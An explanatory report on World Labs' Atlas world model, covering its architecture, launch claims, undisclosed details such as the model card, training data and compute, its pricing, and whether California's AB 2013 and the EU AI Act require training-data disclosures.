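# World Labs' Atlas launch: what was disclosed, what was withheld, and how far its benchmarks can be trusted

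## What Atlas is and what World Labs announced

Atlas is an AI model that produces images and video of a scene from camera positions the user chooses. It can also reconstruct the scene's 3D shape from a few photographs. World Labs developed the model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher who once directed Stanford University's AI Lab, co-founded the company in 2024. By the launch, it had raised $1.2 billion from backers including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026). Its earlier product, Marble, creates 3D worlds from image or text prompts, according to World Labs' *Marble* (2025). The company introduced Atlas on 1 September 2026 in a blog post, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), and at first let only selected partners use it.

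World Labs calls Atlas a world model, meaning an AI model that generates or predicts how an environment looks and changes, here as images, video or 3D geometry. On launch day, a cofounder posting as jcjohns answered questions in a Hacker News thread started by johnsutor (2026) and agreed that people use the term for different things. World Labs sorts world models into renderers, which output views of a world; simulators, which predict how a world responds to actions; and planners, which predict the actions an agent such as a robot should take. The cofounder placed Atlas somewhere between renderer and simulator. It doesn't output actions, so it can't control a robot by itself, though it might help train a model that does.

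### Three photos of a house

One launch demonstration uses three ground-level photos of one property, showing the garden, the cottage next to it and the main house. This example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of 3D vision.

Each photo has a camera pose, which consists of three numbers for the camera's position in 3D space and three for its orientation. A camera path is a sequence of poses, such as a slow climb from the garden gate to a point above the roof.

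Novel view synthesis is making an image of a scene from a viewpoint that no input image shows. In the demonstration, Atlas generates an aerial view of the property, first from the garden photo alone. The garden matches the photo, but everything else is invented. With the cottage photo added, the cottage is also correct, but Atlas still invents the house to the left. With all three photos, World Labs says, the whole scene is accurate. The company summarizes this as "the more it sees, the less it imagines". A single generated frame can therefore be partly based on the input photos and partly guessed, and a viewer who hasn't seen those photos can't tell which parts are which.

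A depth map gives, for every pixel of an image, the distance from the camera to whatever that pixel shows. A pixel on the front door might hold the value 6 metres. A pointmap is a prediction that gives each pixel a point in 3D space. Getting from depth to points takes only some school geometry. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the door handle appears 200 pixels to the right of the image's centre, at a depth of 6 metres. The handle then lies 6 × 200 / 1,000 = 1.2 metres to the right of the line along which the camera points. The same sum with the vertical offset gives its height relative to that line, and the camera pose then carries the point into a coordinate system that all three photos share. In symbols,

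$$X = R\,(d\,K^{-1}p) + t$$

where $p$ is the pixel, $d$ its depth, $K$ a matrix describing the lens, and $R$ and $t$ the camera's direction and position. A wrong depth puts the door handle in the wrong place, and so does a wrong pose.

The cofounder explained in the thread that software can predict the poses of photos taken in the same place only if some object or part of the scene is visible in more than one of them. The garden photo therefore needs to show a corner of the cottage. The user can also position images in space by hand, even unrelated ones, and Atlas will generate something to connect them.

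The points from all three photos together form a point cloud. Up close, it is a scatter of coloured dots with gaps between them, and it has no dots where no camera looked, such as the back of the house. 3D Gaussian splats instead store the scene as many small translucent blobs, which a computer can render quickly from any angle. The blobs overlap, so a wall looks like a continuous surface. World Labs says Atlas fills the gaps in a point cloud and turns it into a complete splat scene.

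Splats are better suited to displaying a scene than to simulating collisions in it. Stevvo, a commenter in the Hacker News thread, called Atlas useless for roughing out video-game levels, because a level needs collisions and splats don't provide them. *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* likewise lists splats separately from "collider meshes" among Marble's outputs. Collider meshes are simplified solid shapes that mark the boundaries of objects for physics simulations.

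### How Atlas generates a view

World Labs describes Atlas as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", and the phrase unpacks into a fairly clear procedure.

Atlas takes in text, images, camera poses and depth maps as a single sequence, and treats a video as a series of images. For the aerial view of the property, the sequence would hold the photos of the garden, the cottage and the main house, each with its camera pose, followed by the pose for the aerial view. Atlas then produces the image for that last pose. World Labs calls the model's input a "spatial context" because every image in the sequence has a position in 3D space.

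"Autoregressive" means that Atlas generates the elements of a sequence one at a time, each conditioned on the ones before it. Language models do this with fragments of words, while Atlas does it with whole images or depth maps. Once Atlas has generated the aerial view, that view can join the sequence, and the next frame along the camera path then depends on it as well as on the three photos. Invented details can persist this way. When someone in the thread asked whether an invented chair would still be there after the camera had turned away and back, the cofounder said yes, and added that Atlas can keep a scene consistent even without building an explicit point cloud or splat scene. The project lead said in the same thread that limits on context length apply to Atlas much as they do to language models, though clever management of the images in the context can extend those limits.

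The sequence format also lets one model do many jobs. For image generation, the sequence is a text prompt followed by an image. For 3D reconstruction, it is photos and poses followed by depth maps. For video, it is photos followed by a camera path and frames.

Within each element, the work is done by diffusion: the model starts from random noise and removes it over a number of steps until a picture is left. Atlas is a rectified flow model, a type of diffusion model that learns to travel from noise to picture in a nearly straight line. In the usual form of the method, training blends a clean image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions,

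$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

and the network learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - x_0$, which is the direction of the line between them. To generate, it starts at pure noise ($t = 1$) and steps back along the predicted direction to $t = 0$. Atlas does this on compressed versions of images, which is cheaper than working on every pixel. Fewer steps give a faster result and more steps usually a better one. The cofounder, asked how long a generation takes, gave no figure and said that it depends on the number of steps, the size of the context, the resolution and the hardware.

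The prediction network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In a transformer, each element of a sequence can draw on the others to a degree that the model learns. World Labs chose it partly because transformers consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which modern chips do well, and because techniques for running language models efficiently carry over. One of these is caching, where the system stores its intermediate results for earlier elements instead of recomputing them for every new frame.

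Atlas takes the camera pose as a direct input, which is the most unusual part of its design. Users of most video models describe the camera movement they want in words. The cofounder also contrasted Atlas with Google's Genie 3, a world model that users steer with keyboard commands, and argued that explicit poses let users shape the generated world by placing images at known positions.

Atlas outputs images, video frames and depth maps, from which it can produce point clouds or splats. The cofounder described a mode for users who want no invented content, in which the model predicts depth only for pixels in the input images and leaves anything the cameras didn't see blank.

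### The launch claims

In the company's own terms, Atlas offers:

- Video of up to one minute at 1440p, along a camera path that the user designs. The one-minute example didn't grow out of a single photo: according to the cofounder, the team placed seven unrelated images in space and had Atlas interpolate between them.
- "Pixel-perfect" camera control. World Labs attached no measured error, in pixels or anything else, to the phrase.
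- Reconstruction of real places from "one to dozens" of images. World Labs says that two or three are typically enough for a faithful result and that the context can hold over a hundred. For one demonstration it gave Atlas between two and twenty-five ground-level photos of Stanford's Main Quad and generated flights high above the campus.
- Reframing of video from as few as three cameras, so that an editor can freeze a moment and move the viewpoint around it. Staff filmed the examples with ordinary phones and action cameras, using three to five views per scene.
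- Robot simulation. World Labs reconstructed two large environments from phone video, using 24 frames for each, and then generated the images that cameras mounted on a simulated robot would record as it moved through them. Atlas can also generate the matching depth readings. For robots that handle objects the claim is weaker: there Atlas "aids in building a simulation".

World Labs also said that Atlas was good at generating ordinary images and 360-degree panoramas, though this wasn't its main purpose. It reported that it had trained a series of increasingly large models, that each increase in computing power had brought new abilities, and that it expected this to continue.

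The word "simulation" may imply more motion than the launch videos showed. A commenter in the thread noticed that time seemed to stand still whenever the camera moved. The cofounder pointed to exceptions, including moving cars in one clip and gentle waves near the end of the one-minute video, but described scene motion as "one area we plan to improve". These examples suggest that, at launch, Atlas was much better at modeling space than change over time.

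### Benchmarks, baselines and model cards

Demonstrations show what a model can do at its best. To measure how well it does in general, developers use benchmarks, which are standard tests with the same inputs and scoring for every model. A reconstruction benchmark might consist of photos of buildings and laser measurements of their real shapes. A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is a rival model run on the same test for comparison. An average error of five centimetres is impressive if the best rival is off by twenty, but disappointing if it is off by one.

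World Labs made two benchmark claims. The first is that human raters judged Atlas better than each of five recent video models at following an intended camera path. The second is that Atlas predicted 3D points from a small set of images with a lower average error than five open-source models built for 3D reconstruction.

Rubloff points out in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that World Labs published no model card, paper or code with the launch post, and that the company measured every published figure itself. A model card states what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it fails. An architect considering Atlas might check one to see whether mirrors and glass walls spoil the depth maps.

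All this matters more because World Labs decided who could try Atlas. Someone with access could upload three photos of their own house, ask for the view from above and compare it with the actual roof. Everyone else saw only the houses that World Labs picked, from the angles it picked, next to rival models that it set up and ran. SiliconANGLE pointed to enthusiastic early users who were posting results on X, but those users chose what to post. Outsiders could rerun the open-source reconstruction models to check the scores that World Labs reported for them, but they couldn't do the same for Atlas.

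### Timeline

The dates of the company's own announcements are those in World Labs' *Research & Insights*, its index of posts.

- 1 September 2026: World Labs announces Atlas and opens early access, meaning use limited to people or firms it has approved.
- September 2026 (the repository gives only the month): Facebook Research (2026) releases a version of VGGT-Ω, one of the rival reconstruction models, retrained for benchmarking.
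- 28 September 2026: World Labs (2026) announces an agreement to join the chip maker AMD.
- 5 November 2026: World Labs releases a browser demo, the subject of World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), in which anyone can move through a set of prepared scenes in real time.
- 12 November 2026: World Labs opens Atlas to the public, with web apps and an interface for developers.

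## Listing what was published, what was missing and what came later

On 2 September 2026, the day after the launch, Marcus Schuler published an article on the AI news site Implicator that listed what World Labs had left out. The table below checks ten items against the launch post.

In the launch post, World Labs named the model type and the kinds of data that Atlas handles, and said that it had trained the model from scratch. It named the five video models and seven reconstruction datasets in its comparisons, and said that it had rerun the rival reconstruction models itself, using the same procedure for all of them. It also disclosed that the rival video models in its camera test received the camera path only as a written description. World Labs acknowledged that better prompts might have helped some of them, which weakens the test.

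For the one-minute video, World Labs mentioned only "a small number of reference images" in its post. The cofounder gave the number, seven, only in a comment in johnsutor's Hacker News thread, where few readers of the post would have seen it.

World Labs asks people to cite the post as an article by the "World Labs Team" in a journal called "World Labs Blog". AI companies often supply citations like this, and the name makes the origin clear enough, but in a list of references the entry looks much like a research paper. A paper normally has named authors and a methods section detailed enough for another team to attempt the same work. It usually also includes ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. The launch post has a technical section of a few hundred words and no ablations. The lack of peer review matters less, since many AI papers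 circulate without it. A company can also edit a blog post at any time, whereas papers usually have numbered versions.

World Labs' index of its posts, which runs to 12 November, contains no paper or model card for Atlas. The table compares the launch post with that index and the company's current home page.

| Item | On 1 September 2026 | In early December 2026 | What its absence stops a reader from checking |
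|---|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | None | None in the index | Which design choices produce the results, and whether another team could reproduce them |
| Model card | None | None in the index | Intended uses and known failures |
| Code or weights | None | No download on the home page; web apps and an API instead | Whether a fixed copy of the model earns the published scores |
| Parameter count | None | No figure; "much larger" than RTFM, a World Labs model from 2025 | Whether Atlas beats its rivals through better design or just greater size |
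| Training compute | No figure | No figure | How quickly Atlas improves with compute, and whether some legal duties apply |
| Training data | "A large diverse corpus of multimodal data" | "Orders of magnitude" more than RTFM had | Benchmark contamination, meaning test data in the training data; also whose images World Labs used |
| Evaluation code and outputs | Scores and the names of rivals and datasets; no code or raw outputs | Nothing further in the index | Whether World Labs ran and scored every model fairly |
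| Price | None | Prices in credits; no confirmed dollar rate for Atlas | What a job costs |
| Release date | None | Released 12 November 2026 | Until November, when outsiders could try the model |
| Named partners | "Select partners", without names | No list on the home page | Whether users independent of World Labs got similar results |

The lack of information about training data has already led to a rumour. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter called JohnnyAPI, who claimed to be a World Labs customer, suspected that the company uses existing 3D models to create its environments. They recalled a seller of such models naming World Labs as a customer in a webinar. This is weak evidence because it is anonymous and second-hand, but a sentence or two about sources in the launch post would have settled the matter.

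### A scaling claim without a curve

Two of the launch claims came with no measurement. One is that Atlas improves as World Labs uses more computing power to train it. The company said that each new level of compute had "unlocked new model capabilities", but didn't say which capabilities appeared at which level.

Developers usually support a claim like this with a scaling curve. They train several models with different amounts of compute, measure each one's error on the same test and plot the results. The points often lie close to a curve of the form

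$$E(C) = E_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $E$ the error, $E_\infty$ the error that would remain however much compute the developer added, and $a$ a constant. The exponent $b$ shows how fast the rest of the error shrinks. If $b$ is 0.15, then a thousand times more compute leaves about 35% of the removable error. If $b$ is 0.03, the same increase leaves about 81%. Performance "improves with increased training compute" in both cases, but an investor would pay for the thousandfold increase much more readily in the first.

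A curve would also help to separate the effect of compute from that of other changes. World Labs trained its series of models "over the course of development", when a team would normally also be improving its data and training methods. If the last model had cleaner data than the first, some of the gain came from the data. To isolate the effect of compute, World Labs would have to keep the method fixed and vary only the scale.

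New abilities are also unreliable evidence. Suppose the error in a generated wall's position falls from 20 centimetres to 10 and then to 5 across three models. Viewers might see nothing usable in the first two and a convincing room in the third, and conclude that an ability had suddenly appeared, even though the error had fallen steadily.

The claim that Atlas improves with scale is probably right, since many kinds of AI model have. But forecasting the next model depends on the rate of improvement, and World Labs gave readers no way to estimate it.

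### Robot simulation and the SceniX engine

The other unmeasured claim concerns robots, and here it's hard even to tell which system did the work.

Atlas's role in navigation is fairly clear. It produces both the reconstructed building and the robot's camera views. World Labs showed examples but no comparison with images from a real robot on the same route. It also didn't report whether the reconstructed doorways were the right width, which matters because a robot has to fit through them.

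Manipulation is harder to simulate. A simulator for teaching a robot to open a kitchen drawer needs the drawer's solid shape, sliding direction, weight and rail friction. None of the data types that Atlas handles includes an explicit value for weight or friction, and a full drawer can look exactly like an empty one. Yet World Labs wrote that Atlas enables simulations "recreating physical interactions with rigid, articulated, and deformable objects", which covers drawers as well as cloth. Some other software presumably supplied the physics.

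The obvious candidate is the simulation engine World Labs acquired when it bought SceniX. World Labs' index dates the purchase to 21 July 2026, six weeks before the Atlas launch. On 28 July, World Labs published a post on turning real places into simulations, training robots in them and moving the robots back to the real world. The Atlas post doesn't mention SceniX, so readers can't tell whether Atlas modelled the objects the robot handles or only the room behind them and the camera views.

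A fairly simple experiment could separate the two contributions. World Labs could build one simulation of the drawer from Atlas's reconstruction and another from a conventional 3D scan, using the same physics engine for both, then train a robot in each and count how often it opens the drawer in the real world. If both robots succeeded about equally often, Atlas would save the labour of scanning without improving the training. That would still be useful, but it's a different claim from simulating physical interactions. The launch post contains no success rate for any robot, real or simulated.

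### What opened on 12 November

People outside World Labs can now use Atlas, which is the clearest change since the launch. The World Labs home page offers four web tools, an API for developers and a connection to the 3D program Blender. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr) tried the tools for its article *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026). Its testers signed up with a Chinese phone number, but they advised users to choose the United States or Canada as their region to avoid problems later.

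Viewfinder turns photos into a scene and lets the user place new cameras in it. Chisel lets the user, or an AI agent, lay out a scene in plain blocks before Atlas adds the detail. Relight changes the lighting of a splat scene. The fourth tool converts splats to meshes, which are surfaces made of small polygons. This partly addresses Stevvo's complaint in the Hacker News thread that Atlas was useless for game levels, but neither World Labs nor 爱范儿 has published a measurement of mesh quality.

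爱范儿's test also turned up practical limits of the kind that a model card might list:

- Viewfinder accepts up to 64 inputs for a real place. At the launch, World Labs said that Atlas could make use of more than a hundred images.
- The user has to move the camera away from its original position before rendering a new view. Turning it on the spot doesn't work, because the tool needs two separate viewpoints to estimate depth. This may be a limit of Viewfinder and not of Atlas, since pans, in which a camera turns on the spot, were among the movements in World Labs' camera test.
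- A new frame takes about a minute and a full splat scene about 15 minutes. On launch day, the cofounder had declined to give any speed.

Hang Chu of Viggle, which makes a competing model called JST-2, has criticised the extra step and time Atlas needs to produce splats. Chu posted a side-by-side comparison, according to 爱范儿. It comes from a competitor, so it deserves the same caution as World Labs' own comparisons.

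Chisel makes it harder to judge Atlas itself, because another model can build the scene that Atlas renders. 爱范儿 asked for an alley in Chongqing on a stormy night, with steep stone steps and a train running through a building. An agent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, built the scene in about half an hour, during which it corrected a bridge pier that was hanging 8.25 metres in the air. Atlas then rendered the result from 12 camera positions, so much of the credit for the alley's layout belongs to Gemini. Ben Mildenhall, who helps lead World Labs, described this as the intended arrangement, with agents building rough geometry and Atlas producing the final images.

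Viewfinder allows a cleaner test, in which someone could photograph a room from ten positions, give Atlas eight of the photos and ask for the views from the other two. Comparing those views with the two withheld photos would show how much Atlas got right. Repeating the benchmark on 3D points would be harder, because it scores a 3D point for every pixel, while 爱范儿 lists Viewfinder's exports as videos and splats. A tester would need to get those points, or the depth maps behind them, through the API.

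### What a job costs

爱范儿 reported that new users receive 10,000 free credits. A frame in Viewfinder costs 50 credits, and a complete splat scene costs 5,000. In Chisel, rendering a set of views costs 160 credits, and the Gemini agent costs 10,000 credits per million output tokens (a token is a short fragment of text).

Converting credits to dollars takes some guesswork. Five days after the release, Foroudian (2026) reported in *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, an article in Dynamic Business, that World Labs had published no comprehensive prices for Atlas on its official site. Foroudian advised businesses to check the rates inside the platform, which may be where 爱范儿 found its figures. The closest public price page is World Labs' *Credits*, which lists 1,250 credits for a dollar, but it covers the API for Marble and doesn't list Atlas. World Labs also bills Marble's API separately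 from the Marble web app, so a credit may not cost the same everywhere.

If the rate does apply, the cost of a typical job is easy to work out. Take one photo of a living room, 20 new views and a full splat scene:

$$20 \times 50 + 5{,}000 = 6{,}000 \text{ credits}, \qquad \frac{6{,}000}{1{,}250} = \$4.80$$

At 爱范儿's speeds, the rendering would take about 35 minutes. Foroudian also mentions an unverified price of $5 per splat scene. At that price, a dollar would buy 1,000 credits and the same job would cost $6. Either way, the job fits within the free allowance and leaves 4,000 credits, too few for a second splat scene.

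A standard Marble world costs 1,500 credits ($1.20), plus a further charge if the system first has to make a panorama from the user's input. A full Atlas scene costs more than three times the basic Marble charge, though the two products don't do quite the same thing.

The free allowance of 200 single frames would also be enough for a decent experiment. A tester could generate 200 views and compare them with real photos they had held back. At a minute each, the frames would take a little over three hours.

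The price of video is much less certain, even though one-minute video was among the main launch claims. 爱范儿 noted that video uses a lot of credits but gave no rate. If World Labs charged for each video frame as it does for a still, a minute at 24 frames per second would cost 72,000 credits, or $57.60. Foroudian's other unverified figure is 50 cents for a minute of real-time exploration. That range is too wide for a film studio to plan a budget. World Labs has disclosed more about Marble. *Credits* lists the costs World Labs observed for one version of that model, which averaged $1.71 per world.

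### What Frameboy and the AMD deal added

On 5 November, World Labs released Frameboy, a browser demo that let the public steer Atlas directly for the first time, at up to 15 frames per second. In the accompanying post, World Labs described Atlas as "a much larger model trained on orders of magnitude more data" than RTFM, its earlier and lighter model for generating frames in real time. "Orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold increase, but World Labs gave no totals for either model, so readers still can't work out the size of Atlas or of its training data.

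Frameboy runs a variant of Atlas that World Labs has heavily optimised for speed. The company says the variant is still "excellent" at producing new views, but it didn't publish benchmark scores for it. Good results in Frameboy therefore don't confirm the September scores, and flaws found there may not be present in the model behind those scores.

World Labs' home page does not list early-access partners, and its community showcase consists of projects built with Marble. The only outside company World Labs has described working with closely is AMD. World Labs announced on 28 September that the two had begun a technical partnership in 2025, starting with training models and running them efficiently on AMD chips. The partnership is a clue to the hardware behind the company's models, but it doesn't show how much of that hardware Atlas used.

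In the same announcement, World Labs said it had agreed to join AMD but didn't mention the price, which was $8.2 billion. AMD already owned a stake from the $1 billion funding round that World Labs (2026) announced in February. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of 2026 if regulators approved it. Li is to become AMD's chief scientist and will continue to lead the World Labs team with Mildenhall and Justin Johnson. The World Labs home page already sends job applicants to AMD's careers site, but that doesn't prove the sale has closed.

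The announcement includes a joint commitment to an open AI ecosystem that includes "widely accessible open models", but it doesn't mention Atlas. It also gives no date or licence, and it doesn't specify whether "open" means that people can download the weights. The companies could meet this commitment by releasing only future models. If they published Atlas's weights, outsiders could learn its parameter count and rerun the benchmarks on a fixed copy of the model, which could fill several rows of the table.

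AMD, World Labs' new owner, also has a commercial interest in the scaling claim. It sells chips for training AI models, so it benefits when customers believe that more compute will reliably produce better models. World Labs may well be right about scaling, but AMD's interest is another reason to want to see the scaling curve.

### Reasons for holding back

Companies often publish little about a model in early access, and World Labs may have had ordinary reasons for doing the same. It gave no reasons in the launch post, so readers can only infer them, and some possible reasons explain the gaps better than others.

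The missing price is the easiest omission to excuse. In September, World Labs may not have known how people would use Atlas or how much computing each job would need, and a trial with a few users is a sensible way to find out. It then published prices with the public release. Atlas went from preview to public release in 72 days, and World Labs says Marble made the same move in two months a year earlier.

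World Labs may also have published no paper or model card because the model was unfinished, and a developer may not want to document something that will soon change. That explanation is more plausible for September than for December. It was never a complete excuse, because World Labs had already chosen a version to benchmark and could have described that one. A short card could have covered the weaknesses the cofounder was discussing on Hacker News the same day, such as the limited motion in scenes.

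Early users may have asked for privacy. A film studio testing a new tool might not want competitors to know. World Labs has named users before, though. *Announcing the World API*, its January 2026 post, described how the architecture service Fenestra was using the company's technology. That was the launch of a finished product, so it's a fair precedent for November and a weaker one for September. World Labs could also have published results from partners without naming them.

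Commercial secrecy is the most lasting reason for withholding information, because it still applies after a product comes out. The weights, training data and exact model size could all help a competitor, and a company about to sell itself for billions has good cause to protect them. The evaluation materials, however, would have revealed little to competitors about how to build Atlas. World Labs could have released the prompts it gave to the rival video models, the clips raters saw, the number of votes and the 3D points Atlas predicted for public test images. With these, outsiders could have recalculated the scores on launch day.

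## Checking which disclosures the law requires

Two laws could limit what World Labs can keep secret about Atlas. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a training data summary too, and to prepare technical documentation that stays private. Whether either law applies depends on who can use Atlas and where. For the AI Act, it also depends on how much computing power World Labs used to train Atlas.

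### California's training-data summary

Section 3111 of California's Civil Code requires a developer to post the summary on its own website before making a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use", even if the system is free. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the law covers systems released since the start of 2022. The legislature amended the section in 2025, but the older text at FindLaw (2025) and the amended text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) contain the same duties.

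The law defines generative AI as AI that can produce "derived synthetic content, such as text, images, video, and audio" resembling its training data, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Atlas produces images and video, so it fits. The law has three exemptions:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity
- systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace
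- systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity.

Atlas, which World Labs offers to artists, game developers and roboticists, fits none of these exemptions. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that small companies and developers of downloadable models get no general exemption either. The law also requires a summary for each update that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, including through retraining. World Labs plans to use Atlas in future versions of Marble, so those versions could need summaries too.

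### September and November

Whether a summary was due in September depended on whether Atlas was "publicly available". World Labs had opened it only to selected partners, and anyone else had to request access. On the most natural reading, a product that its developer can refuse to supply isn't publicly available, so no summary was due yet.

The first reading seems stronger because the deadline depends on when the system becomes publicly available, a phrase the act doesn't define. The opposing argument relies on the act's definition of a developer as someone who makes AI for members of the public. Only affiliates and hospital medical staff are excluded from "members of the public", so an unrelated film studio with early access would be included. But that definition only determines who counts as a developer.

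The November release is a much simpler case. Anyone could sign up from 12 November, and 爱范儿 recommended the United States as one of the regions to choose, so Californians presumably had access. On a plain reading of the law, World Labs had to post a summary before that date. The duty may have begun a week earlier, when the Frameboy demo opened a variant of Atlas to everyone.

On 16 November, World Labs' home page linked to the company's terms of service, privacy policy and security page, but not to a training-data summary. The company's index of posts doesn't list one either. This doesn't establish a breach, because the law requires only that the summary be somewhere on the developer's website, and it could be on a page that neither of these links to.

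The same duty has applied to Marble since 1 January. A May 2026 index of World Labs documentation lists pages on Marble's prices, export formats and release notes, but none on training data. Once AMD owns World Labs, readers may also have to check a second website.

### How much World Labs has said elsewhere

The closest thing to a summary of the training data is one sentence in World Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2025), which says that besides users' content, the company may train its models on "publicly available data, licensed datasets, and synthetic data". The policy is dated 12 November 2025, exactly a year before Atlas's public release. It covers all the company's models, and the word "may" leaves open which sources World Labs used for any one of them.

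World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) also lets the company train on what users upload. Paying users can opt out of future training, while users with free accounts give a licence they can't revoke. Someone who tries Atlas on photos of their living room may therefore be supplying training data for a later model.

The table sets the twelve topics that a California summary must cover against these two documents and the company's posts about Atlas.

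| Topic | What World Labs has said |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | May use users' content, public data, licensed datasets and synthetic data |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | Only "to improve our Services" |
| Number of data points (a range is enough) | "Orders of magnitude" more than for RTFM |
| Types of data points | "Multimodal"; no breakdown |
| Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or all are in the public domain | Not stated; promises reasonable measures to respect intellectual property |
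| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | May use licensed datasets |
| Whether the data include personal information | May use uploads, which can show people |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | May use aggregated data from paying users |
| Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data | Anonymises paying users' data where feasible |
| When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues | No dates |
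| When the developer first used the data | No date |
| Whether development involved synthetic data | May use it |

A full answer to all twelve would still be fairly general, because the law requires a "high-level summary". World Labs could describe a source as "public 3D research datasets" without naming each one, which might not tell a reader whether the training data included photos from a reconstruction benchmark. The company would, however, have to state whether it had bought or licensed data. That could help in assessing the rumour on Hacker News that it trains on 3D models from a commercial seller, although a "yes" alone wouldn't identify the seller.

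### The challenge in court

AB 2013 is still in force but is being challenged in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general in late 2025, arguing that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued, PPC Land (2026) reported. The judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that this is not a ruling that the law is constitutional.

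Much of the dispute is about what kind of speech a training-data summary is. xAI says California is forcing it to speak and wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that its rule closely fits a compelling interest. California regards the summaries as factual statements about a product, which courts judge more leniently. Bernal treated them as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

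xAI also says that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect, so forcing it to publish one would take its trade secrets. California replies that the company hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state's position looks stronger for broad categories like those in World Labs' privacy policy than it would for a detailed list of suppliers. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The twelve topics are broad enough to make that a fair question.

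The Knight Institute filed a brief in support of transparency in July, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Popular AI reported that the appeals court hadn't published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns temporary relief for xAI alone, so a win wouldn't automatically release World Labs from the duty. The court's reasoning could still help other developers challenge the law.

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, so its enforcement is less certain than the duty to disclose. A legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule.

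### The EU's test for general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A model first placed on the EU market after that date, as Atlas would be, gets none of the extra time that the Act allows for older ones. The provider must do four things:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
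- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content, using the European Commission's template.

Only the last of these, the public summary, requires a company to publish information about its training data. The template calls for the main types of source, the size of the data in broad ranges and the most heavily used web domains. The number of parameters and the training compute belong in the technical documentation, so even if the Act covers Atlas in full, World Labs could give those figures to regulators without publishing them. Releasing the weights under an open licence could remove some of the documentation duties, but not the duty to publish the summary.

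Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Atlas meets the second condition because it generates images and 360-degree panoramas from text prompts.

The test allows exceptions for models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, even if their training passed the compute threshold. World Labs could point out that image generation isn't Atlas's main purpose. But it markets Atlas as an "omni model" that performs many tasks, which would make the exception hard to claim.

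That leaves compute. For a transformer, a common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or small pieces of data, that the model processes in training. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach $10^{23}$ operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens. World Labs has published neither number for Atlas. A California summary would give a rough count of data points, but an image can contain hundreds of tokens and the parameter count would still be missing.

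Outsiders can at least judge how high the threshold is. If one modern AI chip performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, then a thousand of them would reach it in

$$\frac{10^{23}}{1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 250{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about three days. A company that had raised $1.2 billion could easily afford that, so Atlas is probably above the line. This is an inference from the company's budget, though, and no substitute for a figure.

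Without a compute figure, outsiders can't tell whether Atlas passed the next threshold, $10^{25}$ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The same thousand chips would need more than nine months to reach the threshold, but ten thousand would need about 29 days.

### Whether Atlas is offered in the EU

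These EU duties apply only if the model is on the EU market. World Labs' terms allow people to use its services only in places the company has authorised, and to pay only from countries listed at checkout. The terms refer to the website and documentation for the list of authorised places, but the home page doesn't give one. 爱范儿's advice on choosing a region doesn't establish whether the model is available in the EU, because it was written for readers in China and didn't mention the EU. Someone in Paris could learn more by trying to sign up and buy credits.

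In its January terms, World Labs classifies its services as "limited risk" under the EU AI Act and forbids uses that would make them "high-risk". This label doesn't exempt Atlas from the duties above, because it concerns what an AI system is used for, and those duties depend on how general the underlying model is. A limited-risk 3D design tool can run on a general-purpose model.

Whether the Act covered the September preview is unclear for another reason. The Act doesn't cover general-purpose models in research or prototyping before they reach the market, but supplying one to a European business for commercial use could count as placing it on the market. World Labs hasn't named its early partners or said where they were based.

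Atlas could also reach the EU through another company's product. For example, an American studio might use the Atlas API in a design app and sell the app in Germany. Under the Commission's guidelines, World Labs would then normally be responsible for the model's documentation, unless it had clearly excluded use in the EU.

### What neither law requires

Most of what World Labs left out in September was its own choice. Neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act requires a developer to publish benchmark code, evaluation protocols, prices, the names of its partners, model weights or a research paper. The AI Act does require providers of systemic-risk models to record how they evaluated them, but only in private documentation. World Labs could therefore comply with both laws without giving readers enough information to recalculate any of its scores.

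It could also do so without a model card. The terms include a warning that generated 3D worlds may misrepresent real "physics, dimensions, or spatial relationships". This is useful to an architect who took "pixel-perfect" literally, but it doesn't specify how large the errors are or which scenes cause them.

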